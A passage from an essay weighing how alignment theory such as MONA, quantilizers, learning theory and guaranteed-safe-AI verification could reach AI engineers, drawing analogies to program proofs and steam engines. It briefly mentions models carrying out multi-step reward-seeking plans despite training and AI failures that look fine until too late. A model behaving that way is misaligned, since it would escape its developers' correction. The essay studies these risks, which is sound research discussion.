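A compiler can reject a program. Companies can restrict how they train a model, but this gives them less control over the result.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two gaps. The stated objective is only a proxy for what the developers want, and training doesn't reliably produce a model that follows the stated objective. Programming has similar gaps between what people want and the specification, and between the specification and the program. A program proof closes the second gap, but no known method does the same for a large trained model. MONA guarantees that training gives no reward for certain multi-step plans, but a model might still carry out such a plan because of earlier training. MONA can therefore discourage these plans but not rule them out, whereas a language designer can ban gotos.

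Research on learning might close some of this second gap. *Learning Theory*, an agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for research into the factors that shape what a model learns, so that developers can turn them into "levers of control". This kind of theory about training may be more useful to engineers than theory about ideal agents.

Kosoy writes that developers who want an AI system to learn human values need to know whether it has enough information to do so in a practical amount of time. However, the usual mathematical guarantees assume that a learner can recover from any mistake. Suppose action A leads permanently to a good outcome in one world and a bad one in another, while action B does the reverse. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in can't rely on trial and error, because the result of its first action is permanent. Many of the AI failures that worry people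 most are irreversible, so this is a serious gap in the theory.

Builders must also be willing to accept the restriction. TypeScript's designers gave up soundness because a sound checker would have rejected too much working JavaScript. Google DeepMind expects the loss of performance from using quantilizers to outweigh their benefits, and Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA in today's systems. If a theory of agents does reach engineers, they may well keep the parts that are easy to adopt and drop the guarantee.

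### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a direct route in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the risk, that the system meets the specification within the model. This resembles a program proof that must also cover the program's surroundings.

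Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His first example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers checked its landing software with a verification tool, which could rule out certain faults in the code but not a defective transistor or a failure elsewhere in the landing. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounted for roughly 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

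Some threats involve surroundings far more complicated than those of a Mars landing. One hope is for a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it will not produce anything harmful. But Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effect would mean simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced whole-cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about it to start from. A multi-year project at Google had mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, and that map took up 1.4 petabytes.

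A commenter complained that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make, since a useful proof might show only that the machine can't synthesize certain known pathogens. This seems right, and it makes the problem much easier. "Refuse any order that contains a sequence on this list" is a statement about text, so an ordinary program proof could cover it. But the proof wouldn't show that the list includes every dangerous sequence, or that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson expects that checking the match would require continuous physical inspection, with access to the hardware and source code that AI companies are unlikely to grant.

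Supporters of guaranteed safety hope that AI will do much of the work. Dickson accepts that it can help with proofs but doubts that it will soon help as much with modeling the world. The experiments with Dafny and TLA+ fit this view, since language models did far better when someone else had supplied the specification. Dickson adds that an AI only as capable as a human expert would be joining fields where experts have already spent millions of hours. Waiting for a much more capable one, he argues, would mean waiting until the danger had arrived.

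For AI-written software, *AI Alignment at Which Abstraction Level* suggests a more modest approach, in which AI systems help people write unambiguous formal specifications that remain in use. Even a failed attempt at a guarantee could be worthwhile if it made people write such specifications. De Gouw and colleagues, for example, found TimSort's bug because they couldn't complete their proof.

### Theory that came after the practice

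Kosoy's comparison with engines also supports a different lesson, because engineers built and greatly improved steam engines for more than a century without the concepts that now make them easier to think about. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. His theory established the maximum efficiency of any heat engine, which nobody could have found just by building better ones.

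Rust partly followed a similar order. Its designers drew on earlier research, but RustBelt's proof came almost three years after version 1.0 and exposed a mistake in a library that people were already using. Similarly, *Catastrophic Goodhart* analyzed KL penalties, which companies already used, and identified conditions under which they fail. Work of this kind may have a better chance of reaching engineers than a new theory of ideal agents, because engineers already use the method and can check whether the conditions apply to their own models.

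Wentworth grants that people can succeed without theory. Markets and reputation got manufacturers to produce good nails before anyone had a rigorous theory of markets. The security of one-time pads, which encrypt each message with a random key used only once, was intuitively obvious long before anyone could prove it. But he argues that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often with disastrous results, because it is hard to tell which parts of a working method matter. He thinks that with a powerful AI system, a failure might look fine until it was too late to correct.

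Alignment theory developed before failures occur would be most valuable where those failures would be hard to notice or recover from. Otherwise, people can learn from the failures themselves, as when engineers improved boilers after explosions and programmers fixed bugs that users reported. OpenAI likewise added safeguards after its staff ran into new kinds of failure.

### Twenty years may be too long

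If Hoare's lag of about twenty years applied here, quantilizers, which date from 2016, would reach ordinary practice around 2036, and a theory completed in 2026 would do so around 2046. The lag in chess was even longer, as Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 47 years after Shannon's paper. Forecasts of when AI will match human researchers range from a few years to several decades, so a twenty-year lag could be harmless or far too long.

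MIRI, which did more than any other organization to establish agent foundations, announced in January 2024 that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe, which doesn't imply that the theory is wrong. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time. She wants to recruit more researchers, since many of the open problems don't depend on one another.

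The lag could also be shorter in AI than it was in programming. Millions of programmers had to adopt structured programming and type checking, and many of them had large amounts of old code. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each can change its methods for the next model. The incentive diagrams of 2019 contributed to MONA after only six years, though so far that idea has moved only from one research group's papers to another's.
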